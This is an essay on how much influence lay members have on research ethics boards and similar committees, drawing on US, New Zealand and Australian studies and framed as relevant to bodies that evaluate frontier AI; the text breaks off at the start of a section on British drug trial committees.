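# How Much Influence Lay Members Have on Technical Committees, and What This Implies for Bodies Evaluating Frontier AI

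## What a lay seat is and how its influence can be measured

A lay member of a technical committee is a full member who holds the seat because he or she has no professional training in the field under review. Lay members sit on committees that approve research on human subjects, local committees that review genetic engineering experiments, panels that advise health services on which treatments to pay for, and panels that award research grants. Researchers have observed and questioned them for decades. This research is relevant to how much influence lay members could have on a body that evaluates frontier AI. Such a body tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and checks how strong their safeguards are.

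The best-known lay seats are on American institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects. *IRB membership* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must have "primary concerns" in nonscientific areas, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through immediate family. The board may invite outside specialists to help with a difficult study, but they cannot vote. A board has no quorum without a nonscientist, which gives that member some procedural weight. In Britain, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere, the equivalent body is a research ethics committee (REC).

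### Why committees have lay seats

One reason for lay seats is independence. Edgar and Rothman, in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, point out that insiders dominate these boards and have to keep working with colleagues whose projects they reject. Most are researchers themselves, so any standard they set for others will later apply to their own work. Outsiders have neither worry, though they can have interests of their own. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, a paper on citizens' forums in health policy, notes that lay participants may favour themselves or their families and lack some of the safeguards officials have, such as oaths of office and a professional ethos. Defenders of such forums reply that they are too brief for anyone to become corrupt. That reply hardly applies to a standing committee, where a member may serve for ten years.

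Lay members may also know how ordinary people understand a risk. Fiorino (1989) gives the example of people who worry more about a nearby hazardous waste site than about radon in their homes, although radon is the greater danger to them. In Fiorino's account, they are using other criteria, such as the damage a decision may do to a community, and are not being irrational. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* adds that nonscientists often know local conditions against which analysts can check their assumptions. At Hanford, a nuclear weapons production site in Washington State, a broadly based working group called for different analyses of the clean-up depending on whether a given area would later become farmland.

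Representation is a more contested reason for lay seats. In 2024 the Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Research Ethics Committee Members* told applicants in England that members "do not represent any interest group". The agency's recruitment policy of April 2026 requires members to reflect the views of the public, including patients and carers. The two statements are compatible only if reflecting a view is something less than speaking for the people who hold it. *Whose voices?*, a study of public involvement in health service planning, describes a Catch-22 in which lay people must be ordinary to represent a community and skilled to be effective in meetings, but become less ordinary as they acquire the skill. *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?* reports interviews in which technical members of Canadian drug committees doubted that two lay members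 could represent a broad range of interests.

Public trust is another reason for lay seats. Around 2000, deaths among research participants and federal shutdowns of research at prestigious US institutions drew heavy press attention. Two national advisory bodies responded by recommending that public members make up at least a quarter of each research oversight board, according to the National Academies' workshop report *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight*. Some board chairs feared that public members would leak information, slow meetings and weaken discussion, and some of these chairs thought nonscientists had nothing to contribute.

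These reasons require different amounts of influence. A lay member who never speaks may still reassure the public, as long as the public doesn't know this. That member contributes no local knowledge, and provides independence only if he or she would object when necessary.

### Nonscientist, unaffiliated, patient, representative

People use "lay" for at least four attributes: having no scientific training, having no tie to the institution, having been a patient, and speaking for a group. One person may have all four or only one. Staff on US boards tend to call anyone in the nonscientist or the unaffiliated seat a "community member", which hides the difference between the two seats.

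| Member | Nonscientist? | Unaffiliated? | Seat the member fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist at the hospital (chair) | No | No | Scientist |
| Pharmacologist at the hospital | No | No | Scientist |
| Research nurse at the hospital | No | No | Scientist |
| The hospital's own lawyer | Yes | No | Nonscientist |
| Retired research director from another institute | No | Yes | Unaffiliated, or "community" |

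The roster fills both reserved seats, but no member is both a nonscientist and an outsider. The only nonscientist works for the hospital, and the "community member" spent a career running studies much like those under review. No member serves as a patient or represents a group.

Some boards fill community seats with scientists. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards between 2007 and 2009. One described a community member who was a retired director of research, a useful colleague but not what people picture when they hear the title. At the National Academies workshop, the president of Western IRB, an independent board that reviews studies for over 60 institutions, counted 80 of its 93 members as unaffiliated community members. Of those 80, 27 were medical doctors and 20 were other scientists, leaving 33 nonscientists.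 An office of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also decided that one person may fill both the unaffiliated seat and the nonscientist seat, so a board of twenty can comply with one lay outsider.

Even "nonscientist" has no settled meaning. In its 2011 *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist under 45 CFR 46*, SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, explained that two US agencies enforce nearly identical wording but interpret it differently. The Office for Human Research Protections asks whether a member's training and occupation would incline them to view research from outside any biomedical or behavioural discipline. The Food and Drug Administration wants someone with little or no scientific or medical training, which rules out nurses and pharmacists. SACHRP preferred to judge members by their outlook and give the seat to someone who does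 not identify with the researchers. A board could then justify seating a long-serving schoolteacher with advanced training in psychology as a nonscientist, and could class a lawyer who specialises in biomedical patents as a scientist.

Under British law, a scientist can now be a lay member if their background is outside the field. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026, define a lay member as someone with no formal qualification related to clinical research or healthcare and no professional experience in either. The Health Research Authority therefore lists people with science degrees, veterinary surgeons and some statisticians as lay. The retired research director in the table would not count as lay if the institute did health research, but the hospital's lawyer probably would. The World Health Organization's definition,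 which *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* cites, is stricter than either country's because it requires both no professional training in biomedicine or clinical research and no affiliation with a research institution.

Patients are another kind of lay member. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, uses "lay member" for someone with personal experience of health or care services, including unpaid carers and advocates (*What lay members do*). Such a person may know more about living with a disease than anyone else on the committee, but may also have a strong stake in the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that lay members bring independence. Belonging to a group also does not guarantee knowledge of it. One board in Klitzman's study relied on an American Indian representative who turned out to know little about the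 culture.

Klitzman complains that most earlier studies pooled nonscientists with unaffiliated members. A finding about "community members" may therefore partly describe unaffiliated people with scientific training, such as retired doctors.

### Deference and its two sources

Deference means adopting an expert's judgement, or not contesting it, because of the expert's standing rather than their reasons. A lay member who agrees with a toxicologist because the toxicologist gave a good argument has not deferred.

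Sometimes the member believes that the expert knows better. A reviewer on the University of Utah's board told @theU, the university's news site, that she relies on other members to do their jobs well so that she can trust their reviews. This is an ordinary division of labour, and scientists on the board presumably rely on other members too.

At other times the member still has a doubt but keeps quiet, because the question might sound foolish, hold up the meeting, or irritate people the member will see again next month. A longtime board administrator without scientific training told Klitzman that she sometimes thinks her questions are stupid. Nobody had set out to disrespect her, but she felt apart in a room of white men in white coats. Being outnumbered makes this worse. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, an essay that touches on the US committees overseeing animal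 research, warns of a high potential for intimidation when one person is both the only nonscientist and the only public member.

Lay members who defer out of trust in the experts and those who defer out of fear both stay silent in the meeting and then vote in favour. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes lay members who rely heavily on scientists' opinions for everything beyond the consent form, and suggests that hierarchy may be the cause. But reliance alone doesn't show whether it is. Collecting a private written opinion from each member before the discussion would help distinguish trust from fear. A member who trusts the experts would have no objection to write down, whereas one who is afraid to speak up would write down an objection and then not raise it in the meeting.

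Lay members are often right to defer to experts. Suppose a toxicologist judges correctly whether a dose is safe nine times in ten, a lay member does so six times in ten, and their errors are independent. Only the toxicologist is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and only the lay member is right in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The toxicologist is therefore right in 36 of every 42 disagreements, or six in seven, so it is sensible for the lay member to defer on dosage. But the lay member may be as good as the toxicologist, or better, at judging whether a frightened parent will understand the consent form, and then has no such reason to defer.

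Whether a lay member's lack of influence is a failure therefore depends on which questions the member gave way on, and why. Even sensible deference has a drawback, because a member who copies the toxicologist's answer adds a vote but not a second judgement.

### Measuring influence

Ideally, researchers would count decisive interventions, which are contributions by a lay member that changed the committee's decision or conditions. Nobody can observe these directly, because that requires knowing what the committee would have done without the contribution. For example, a pharmacologist on the committee might have been about to raise the same point. Researchers therefore use substitute measures, each of which is inaccurate in a different way.

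The cheapest way to measure lay members' influence is to ask the members. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 nonscientist and 135 scientist members about their roles, and 89% of the nonscientists and 62% of the scientists responded. Such surveys reach current members, so they miss anyone who felt useless and resigned. Those who remain have reason to think the work worthwhile, which pushes up their estimates of their influence, although an intimidated member may underrate a comment that others took seriously.

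Chairs can compare many members over many years, but they often help choose those members and they run the discussion, so when they criticize the lay seat they are partly criticizing themselves. They are also likely to remember one striking intervention better than fifty meetings in which the lay member said nothing. In Klitzman's study, 28 of the 46 interviewees were chairs or co-chairs, and only one of the seven ordinary members was a nonscientist. Klitzman did not observe any meetings.

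Recordings of meetings don't depend on what participants remember. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012) used coded transcripts of 17 audiotaped panel meetings, along with interviews with 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Transcripts are good evidence of marginalization, which is when a member holds a seat but gets little speaking time, few review duties or little weight. They are weaker evidence of influence, since they can make talkative members look more influential than they are and they miss comments sent in before the meeting. People may also behave better when they are being recorded, and the boards that admit researchers may be the ones with the least to hide.

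On panels that score applications, researchers can compare each member's score before and after discussion. This shows whether a member's score changed, but not why. A lay member who shifts towards the scientists may have heard a good argument or may have deferred to them. Votes are an even cruder measure, because a committee that works by consensus produces few split votes, and the tally doesn't record a new safety condition added to an approved study.

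The remaining method compares panels with and without lay members, or with many and few. AAHRPP's *University of Utah IRB* describes a board at the university on which only two of ten members are scientists. A researcher could compare its decisions with those of an ordinary board, but panels differ in more than their membership. The university created this board out of concern for disadvantaged populations, so its chair, its members' motives and perhaps its caseload would also differ. Randomly assigning applications to the two boards would remove only the difference in caseload. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of any design that examined how membership affects decisions.

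These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A committee of ten reviews 50 applications in a year and discusses each for 20 minutes, or 1,000 minutes in total. The lay member speaks for ten minutes in the whole year, which is 1% of the time, when an equal share would be 100 minutes. She uses one of those minutes to ask what will happen after the trial to participants who improve on the drug. Nobody had thought about it, and the committee refuses approval until the sponsor has a plan. A statistician on the same committee speaks for 150 minutes and changes no decision. The statistician is fifteen times as influential by speaking time, but a count of decisive interventions gives one to the lay member and none to the statistician. Neither count measures whether the change was a good one.

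Rare interventions are also easy to miss. If the lay member changes one decision in fifty, a researcher who watches 20 reviews has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no change. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the researcher would need to watch 149. Comparing panels with and without a lay member would take far more reviews. Suppose the lay seat raises the share of applications that a committee turns down from 10% to 12%, which is again one decision in fifty. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% significance level, the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 7,700 applications, split evenly between the two groups. The UK's 87 research ethics committees together review about 6,000 a year, according to the Health Research Authority's 2024 figures.

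## Community members on research ethics boards in the United States

Before they meet, American boards assign each application to one or more reviewers, who study it closely and open the discussion. The primary reviewer presents the study, a secondary and sometimes a tertiary reviewer add comments, and then anyone else may speak. A community member's contribution depends partly on which of these roles they have.

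### What community members do in meetings

The best evidence comes from the 17 meetings that Charles Lidz and colleagues taped at large medical research centers for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. They defined community members as unaffiliated members, who could be scientists. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), an earlier outline of the team's method, lists what they recorded about each speaker, including training and whether the person was a staff member, a reviewer or a member with no assignment. They also coded remarks by topic. Under the UMass Medical School coding manual, for example, a remark counted as "disclosure" if a reviewer wanted participants to have more or clearer information about the study.

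Community members were seldom primary reviewers, and in interviews they said they were hesitant to take on the role. As secondary or tertiary reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same positions. But they played a markedly greater role when they had no assignment, and they focused more than other reviewers on what participants would learn from the consent process.

Comparing community members with other members who are not assigned to review a study sets a low standard. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), by much the same team, reports on meetings at eight of the top 25 academic medical centers funded by the NIH. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion of each study, and other members contributed little. The paper concludes that smaller boards might do the job equally well, since the law requires only five members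 and some surveys put the average at 15 or more.

A "markedly greater role" might still amount to very little speaking time. Suppose a board of 15 discusses an application for 20 minutes. The primary reviewer speaks for eight minutes, the chair for six and the secondary reviewer for three, which leaves three minutes for the other 12 members. If the community member speaks four times as long as each of the remaining 11, he or she gets 48 seconds and they get 12 seconds each. That could be enough time to point out a serious omission in a consent form.

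In the recordings, when community members did review an application, they were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality. Yet an earlier comparison of physicians, nurses and unaffiliated members by Rothstein and Phuong, which Klitzman summarises, found the unaffiliated members less likely to name confidentiality and privacy as very important to them personally. The lay members in the two studies may simply have differed. Lay reviewers may also raise confidentiality often, even if it isn't what they care about most, because they can say something useful about it without knowing any pharmacology.

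Seventeen meetings is a small sample. The team interviewed 15 community members, and if a similar number spoke on the tapes, a few talkative people could account for much of the pattern.

### Why they might speak more without an assignment

The most likely reason that community members said less about the applications they were assigned is that a designated reviewer is supposed to assess the whole protocol (the detailed plan of a study, including its design, doses and statistics). A lay reviewer can do little with much of this except repeat the researchers' account or agree with the primary reviewer. Secondary reviewers also speak after the primary reviewer, who may have already made their points. A community member with no assignment can ignore the pharmacology and speak only when something seems wrong, and the consent form is the part of the application that every member can read.

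The pattern may be due as much to the scientists as to the community members. A scientist who isn't assigned to review a study probably has another to present that day, and may trust a colleague to have checked this one. Community members have fewer reviews to prepare, so they would have more time to read the consent forms for every study. If so, they stand out mainly because the scientists don't speak about studies they weren't assigned.

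Chairs can also get community members to speak by asking them to. Some of the boards in Klitzman's interviews do not use community members as main reviewers, but their chairs try to call on them regularly for comments. Remarks a chair invites are weaker evidence of a member's confidence than remarks the member volunteers. Boards may also give lay reviewers the simplest studies, about which nobody has much to say, and this would make them look quiet as reviewers even if they were not shy.

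How a board should use its community members depends on why they hesitate. If they hesitate because nobody has trained them, training would make them better reviewers. But if the reviewer's job doesn't suit them, making them primary reviewers would take them away from what they do well.

Boards disagree about whether community members should be primary reviewers. One told Klitzman that it prefers not to give physicians or scientists the job and sometimes gives it to community members. When a board director asked an online forum whether other boards did so, the answers varied. One board decides based on each person's CV, according to Relias Media's *Finding the best role for community members*. At the University of Utah, a board member named George presents studies alongside a primary reviewer, who is usually a scientist. She is the designated advocate for children and, according to @theU,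 helps decide how risky a study is for them and therefore how many parents must consent. Her role goes well beyond editing, though she also corrects grammar. Recordings of boards that use lay reviewers in this way would help distinguish a lack of training from a poor fit for the role.

### Respect and intimidation

In 2000 Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 unaffiliated or nonscientist members of research ethics boards by telephone. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* reports that 94% had positive experiences working with the scientists on their boards, while 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected. These percentages correspond to 30 and 28 people, so at least 26 of the 32 reported both.

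The two answers are easier to reconcile given that these members had served an average of 8.4 years. On a board that met monthly, that would be about 100 meetings, and someone who felt humiliated at two of them could be among the 88% while being content with the other 98. The 88% figure shows that intimidation is common across members, but not how often it happens to any one of them or how often it stops anyone from raising a concern.

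One interviewee, who had a background in research though his board counted him as a nonscientist, did raise a concern. He knew something about a drug under discussion and asked whether anyone had checked if two adverse events were related to patients not following the instructions. He said the others looked at him "like you just landed from Krypton" and went on talking. If his account is fair, the board ignored a reasonable scientific question because of who asked it, and his scientific training did not prevent this.

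Sengupta and Lo's sample probably leaves out the people with the worst experiences. They looked for members with more than six months' service on medical boards at well-funded public institutions, contacted more than 20 boards, and reached members of 11. Klitzman suspects that many unaffiliated members leave much earlier than the 8.4-year average because they feel ill prepared or overwhelmed.

Emily Anderson's interviews have a similar bias. She told boards in two Midwestern cities that she wanted to talk to lay members, and 16 people from 11 institutions quickly got in touch. *Be creative in seeking out unaffiliated members* (2006) reports her view that these were probably the more active members, since someone who "just shows up at meetings" would be unlikely to volunteer. Her sample has an advantage over most others because, apart from a pharmacist on a social and behavioural research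 board, she chose only people who were both nonscientists and unaffiliated, so her results are not mixed up with those of retired doctors or hospital employees. Most felt well treated and respected by other members, but many were intimidated by sitting down with professors and scientists.

Some community members felt intimidated for mundane reasons. Several said that nobody had introduced them to the committee, and some were still unsure who everyone was after a year. They appreciated a compliment on a good point, or a call from the administrator after a meeting to ask if they had questions. Boards could easily reduce this kind of intimidation, and a board that doesn't introduce its members has little reason to blame the difficulty of the science.

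According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, nonscientists on the NIH's 14 boards said in a survey that they contributed actively to decisions and that others listened to them. But members at academic health centers said they felt ill prepared and not respected. The NIH boards had 28 nonscientists, an average of two each, so many of them probably served alongside another nonscientist. Some also worked for the NIH, which may have made them more comfortable among its scientists than an outsider would be. But employees are also less independent, so the nonscientists who are most comfortable speaking may not be the ones with the most freedom to object.

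People can also feel intimidated because of how they see their own role. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study that compared nonscientist board members with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a community. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisers saw themselves as experts on their community and its experiences. Both groups may have known equally little about trial design, but only the advisers expected scientists to defer to them on any subject.

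It is unclear whom community members think they are speaking for. Joan Porter surveyed unaffiliated and nonscientist members in the 1980s. According to Klitzman's summary, they saw themselves as having various roles and valued assertiveness and good communication. Tumilty and colleagues note that representing participants ranked fairly low among their priorities in the 1986 survey. Sengupta, however, said that one of the main reasons her interviewees wanted to join was to represent human subjects, and some had seen a son or daughter go through a clinical trial. Members may join for that reason and then find that the meetings call for something else. On the tapes, community members appeared to give a nonscientist's view of the protocol and the consent form more than to represent the community, which is closer to what Porter's respondents described.

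### How boards find and prepare them

Klitzman contacted board leaders at every fourth institution on a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding, and interviewed leaders at 34 of those 60 institutions. Recruitment seemed unsystematic, and boards often found community members by word of mouth. Most of Anderson's interviewees had also joined because someone they knew asked them. One had met a board member because their children went to the same school. Many had previously worked for the university or the board, or had served on the board. Only three had approached a board on their own initiative, including a recent retiree who wanted volunteer work that did not involve stuffing envelopes.

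Recruiting through acquaintances can produce capable members, but it weakens the case for calling them independent. One woman in Klitzman's study had been her board's administrator, left, and later came back to chair it. She then stayed on as a community member with no formal tie to the institution, while managing the office of a small research company whose studies needed the same board's approval.

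Butcher (2020), a retired scientist, describes a similar route in *Community Member's Perspective*. He joined the board at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, after talking to his own physician, who was then its head. He had spent more than 50 years in research and 25 on review boards, where he had represented the needs of institutional scientists. He had also worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina and had submitted his own studies to its board. He presents his scientific background as something that many other community members could not offer, and he is surely right that it is useful. But it is hard to see how it helps the board find out what a person without that background would think of a study.

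Members who are new to research get little help. Of Sengupta and Lo's 32 interviewees, 23 had received printed material before their first meetings, ten had observed sessions and only seven had a formal orientation. An orientation could be a half-day of working through the materials or a one-hour conversation with the administrator and chair. Klitzman heard of a few rich institutions with a full-time employee to train members, including one with 220 members, but most community members got little or no orientation. One was told to do what everyone else was doing, which means saying little on a board where most members are quiet.

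Giving lay members and scientists the same training can be part of the problem. Anderson found that boards often did this, even though the scientists arrived with far more experience of research. In *Expert tips for retaining community members*, a volunteer community member named Hough recalls not knowing what she was doing until her first review. She kept a notebook of rules and terms that her board had not explained to her, and copied it for new members. A colleague later turned the idea into a manual that boards now use nationally.

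Boards also find it hard to keep community members. One chair told Klitzman, "We've had a few disasters, though they don't last very long." The chair may have meant members who never read the papers or members who objected too often, and we can't tell which from an interview with the chair alone.

### The consent form as the usual task

Boards most often want community members' help with the consent form, which explains a study to people who are thinking of joining it. Nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who answered the NIH survey, about 18 people, thought that reviewing this form was their primary duty, according to *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*. Most of Sengupta and Lo's interviewees believed that they made real contributions to their boards, particularly by making consent forms clearer.

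This division of labour makes sense because doctors know what all the words mean, and one chair told Klitzman how hard it is for them to read a form as somebody with a sixth-grade education would. Lay members' lack of medical training helps here, but less than it might seem, because they are rarely typical readers. Among Sengupta and Lo's 32 interviewees, 23 had graduate or professional degrees, including three lawyers and six people with PhDs. The same chair praised a law professor on the board as a strong advocate of clear forms. A law professor may notice bad writing that a cardiologist misses, but neither can tell from their own reading what a person who left school at twelve would understand. To find out, a board would have to try out the form on such people.

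On some boards, lay members' reading of the form can delay a study. The chair who praised the law professor said the board gives extra weight to community members when deciding whether to ask for a minor revision or postpone a study to a later meeting. If the form is unclear, the board postpones the study. Researchers dislike delay, so this gives lay members something close to a temporary veto. This is one chair's account of one board, which may be unusual because some of its physicians treat vulnerable patients and take a particular interest in community representation.

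On other boards, assigning lay members to review consent forms keeps them out of the rest of the work. Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, complains in *Nurture input from community members* that they "tend to get shunted into things they're going to be 'good' at". He points out that they share responsibility for whether the whole protocol meets the legal criteria for approval. Sengupta likewise wanted chairs to stop lay members from feeling like "just an editor for consent forms".

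The objection to the editor's role is that a clearer form lets people refuse a dangerous procedure, which is valuable, but doesn't make the procedure safer. Lay members might have useful opinions about the procedure itself. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations would classify them. The public may be overestimating those risks, or the regulations may leave out something the public cares about, but a board that confines its lay members to the form will never discuss which.

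How scientists treat lay members does not fully explain this narrowness. Tumilty and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen little explicit ethical analysis in board meetings, where much of the discussion concerns interpreting the regulations or documents for participants. Community members who concentrate on consent are therefore adding to work the whole board already does.

Klitzman concludes that community members' input was sometimes very important, but only a few interviewees described such cases. This is weak evidence that the cases are rare. The interviews lasted about two hours and were mainly about research integrity, though one sample question was whether unaffiliated and nonscientist members saw the issues differently. Nobody asked the chairs to list from their records the decisions that a lay member had changed. Klitzman also warns that a qualitative study like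 this is not designed to measure how common things are.

Some of the contributions that chairs valued were not part of the job. One chair was pleased that clergy on the board had talked about its studies in church on Sundays and helped to recruit participants. Klitzman objects that the regulations do not intend this and that it can create conflicts of interest. For example, a minister who has recommended a study to a congregation is badly placed to tell the board that it is too risky.

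### A board with a lay majority

The University of Utah has tried a different design with its Panel C, where eight of the ten members are nonscientists. The panel grew out of discussions about social justice during the pandemic and after the murder of George Floyd. Staff wondered what would change if most of a panel came from the community, and the university found some pilot funding. According to AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, the founders recruited through community leaders whom Heather Brown had come to know over 13 years of connecting researchers with participants. These were also personal contacts, but they came from outside the university's own circle of researchers. Members have links to Black, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and LGBTQ+ communities. Some work with refugees or prisoners, and one teaches third-grade students on the autism spectrum.

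Training is also much more gradual than elsewhere, as *Who's at the Table?* (Brown, Kost and Falwell, 2025) describes. New members first meet an administrator one to one. The whole group then reviews a practice study, working in pairs with an experienced primary reviewer as a mentor. At their first official meeting, they review one real study in the same way. At the second meeting the mentor is only on call, and by the fifth each member reviews a study alone. The panel therefore treats reviewing as a skill that lay people can learn, whereas most of the boards in the interview studies seem to have assumed that members either already had the skill or lacked it.

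AAHRPP gives one example of a change that Panel C brought about. Scientists were planning a study that involved a potentially risky surgical procedure on healthy participants, who could expect no medical benefit, and were worried about how to describe it. They asked to present the study to the panel, and changed the language of the consent form as a result of its review. The review was plausibly decisive, but its effect was limited, because the scientists had already identified the problem and asked for help with the wording, and AAHRPP mentions no change to the surgery. Although lay members were a large majority of the panel, their recorded success was on consent language, which community members on other boards also usually handle.

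The panel may have had a wider effect by helping to include Spanish speakers in research. One member told AAHRPP he was proud of getting more consent forms translated into Spanish, and Brown's slides present a policy on including Spanish speakers as a highlight of the panel's work. Such a policy affects every later study it covers, so researchers who counted only changes to individual applications would miss its effect. They would also miss the advice that panel members give investigators before a study reaches any board, which is meant to prevent the board from sending the study back.

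Utah's experience is still hard to generalise from. Scientists and staff pick the studies they think suit community review, so the panel's record doesn't show what a lay majority would do with an ordinary caseload. Brown, who helped create the panel and votes on it, is also an administrator of the university's boards. Nearly everything public about the panel's results comes from the people who run it or from an accreditor's newsletter headlined "A Powerful Voice for Disadvantaged Populations", which was unlikely to report the panel's mistakes.

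### How thin the research is

Tumilty and colleagues searched for every empirical study in English on the membership and expertise of research ethics boards, with no limit on date or country. After removing duplicates and obviously irrelevant titles, they screened 136 papers and kept 38, of which 16 dealt only with the United States. Of the 38, 19 used surveys, 13 used interviews, 5 were case studies that combined surveys, interviews and documents, and 1 used a deliberative writing exercise. The methods did not include recordings of meetings, so most of what researchers know about these boards comes from what people remember and are willing to say.

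The review came out in October 2025, but its literature search dates from February 2022. The main American evidence is older still. Sengupta and Lo did their interviews in 2000, Anderson published hers in 2006, Klitzman finished in 2009, and the articles based on recorded meetings appeared in 2012. Boards may have become better or worse at using community members since then. Panel C shows that at least one university has changed its approach, and its meetings would be a good subject for the kind of recording that Lidz and colleagues did.

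More recordings would not be enough to show whether community members improve decisions. Researchers can show that two boards decided differently, but they have no agreed way to tell which protected participants better. Tumilty and colleagues cite a 2023 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on the need for measures of the quality and effectiveness of board review. They also found no studies on including the perspectives of people who had taken part in research.

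## Research ethics committees with a larger lay share

On many American boards, only one or two lay people sit with a dozen or more scientists and staff. If lay members say little because the scientists outnumber them, giving them more seats should increase their influence. Committees in New Zealand, Britain and Sweden give lay members a third or even half of the seats, so they offer a partial test of this idea.

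Extra lay votes count for little on a committee that works by consensus. A second lay member may matter more by supporting the first, because it is easier to press an objection when somebody else in the room shares it. Having more lay members also makes it more likely that at least one will notice a problem. If each has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw that the scientists have missed, and they think independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six will catch it (1 − 0.9⁶). Six retired managers with similar backgrounds would do worse, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

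### New Zealand after the Cartwright Inquiry

In *How Much Influence Do Various Members Have within Research Ethics Committees?*, McNeill, Berglund and Webster (1994) asked members of Australian committees how much influence various members had. Their answers are indirect evidence, since a member with a reputation for influence may get credit for decisions the committee would have made anyway. The paper opens with a warning from New Zealand, where poor committee review had contributed to the suffering and death of many women.

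That case began at National Women's Hospital in Auckland. Between 1966 and 1982, doctors there withheld treatment from women with carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that can turn into cervical cancer, and some of the women developed cancer and died. Judge Sylvia Cartwright led a public inquiry, which reported in 1988. *Lay members of New Zealand research ethics committees* (Gremillion, Tolich and Bathurst, 2015) explains that she wanted lay people to hold a significant number of seats on ethics committees, as a check on the narrowness of a single profession. Before the inquiry, the hospital's own committee had relied on a retired coroner and a pharmacist for its lay viewpoint.

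Lay people came to fill half the seats on most New Zealand committees and to chair all those that review health research. Cartwright's reforms also limited them to two three-year terms. That six-year limit is shorter than the average time Sengupta and Lo's American interviewees had already served.

Gremillion and colleagues interviewed eight lay members, identified by pseudonyms, from five committees, and received comments from four current or former chairs. All eight described their committees as collegial and said they had equal standing with other members. A former chair of a health committee agreed that lay members were equal in numbers and "substantially in comments and decisions". By contrast, most of Sengupta and Lo's interviewees had at some point felt intimidated or disrespected.

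Some of the eight also recalled times they had pushed back. Hilda, who sat on a university committee, insisted that a health project headed for a quick review go to a national health committee for a full one. She "had to put [her] foot down" but got her way, so this is a fairly clear case of decisive intervention. She received a modest payment for attending and said it made her feel independent of the university.

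Samantha's committee reviews social research by government agencies and community groups. She questioned the usual rule that children under 16 need a parent's consent to take part. She had worked with young people at risk and knew that this consent could be virtually impossible to get, so she asked whether research should always exclude the most vulnerable. As a lay member, she used local knowledge to argue for relaxing a restriction, although people often expect lay members to protect participants by adding restrictions.

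On the health committees, lay members used the committee's power to refuse approval. Some researchers brought jargon-filled information sheets that overseas drug companies seemed to have written. The lay members sent these back and reported that some researchers were grateful, because they could now tell the company that the committee required changes. Lay members can do this without knowing pharmacology, as long as their colleagues back the refusal.

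These are members' accounts of their own committees. New Zealand had about 120 lay members at the time, so eight is a reasonable number for an interview study. However, one of the three researchers already knew every participant, and one had chaired a health committee as a lay member himself. Only one of the four chairs who commented was an academic, so the study provides little evidence about whether the scientists also saw lay members as equals.

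### Why the lay role stayed vague

Although lay members held half the seats on New Zealand committees, most of them did much the same job as lay members in the United States, who held one or two. They put themselves in the place of the research participant and checked that the information sheet made sense. Gremillion and colleagues cite a survey of 29 community members in which 90% rated ensuring informed consent as very important, but only 32% rated ensuring that the community would benefit from the research as highly.

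This is partly because committees defined lay members by what they were not. Cartwright was responding to a medical scandal, so "lay" came to mean "not medical". That distinction is useful on a health committee but means little at a university where most applications come from the social sciences and humanities. The committee at one such university consisted entirely of its own employees. The lay member, Edith, was an administrator who had trained as a researcher, and she described her job as trying to be "the 'other'".

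Lay members also heard conflicting accounts of what they were for. Two chairs of university committees wanted people with links to the community. The head of the body that accredits New Zealand's committees thought lay members were "(largely) meant to be competence not representationally based". The five university lay members had joined because of some professional or community knowledge, but none emphasised it when describing what they did.

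Treating lay members as equals may have made their role less distinct. Jane said that members' backgrounds were not apparent in her committee's discussions, and that she didn't know who all the other lay members were. A committee that treats lay members like everyone else is unlikely to turn to them for a distinctive view.

The scientists may already have been asking the questions that lay members saw as their own. For *Human research ethics in practice*, Gillam, Guillemin and colleagues interviewed 34 ethics committee members of all kinds and 49 health researchers in the Australian state of Victoria. Many committee members judged a study by imagining themselves or a close relative taking part in it, and researchers described doing the same with their own projects. A lay member who does this adds another person's view, which can still be valuable because a surgeon and a bus driver may feel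 very differently about a biopsy, but it will not look like a separate role.

The members with the clearest roles drew on something specific in their background. Samantha drew on her work with young people. Marilyn was a lawyer, and the whole table turned to her on legal issues. Laura Lee had no university education and treated this as a qualification, telling her colleagues that if she didn't understand an information sheet, the participants wouldn't either. This is the strongest form of the argument for having lay members read consent forms. Marilyn warned that lay members lose this advantage as they pick up medical vocabulary, which is a reason to limit how long they serve.

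Lay members can have influence even when their role is vague. Hilda, for example, changed where a project was sent for review without claiming to represent anyone or to have special knowledge. The New Zealand interviews provide some evidence that extra lay seats do not create a distinctive lay viewpoint, but weaker evidence that those seats fail to give lay people power.

### Medical dominance on British drug trial committees

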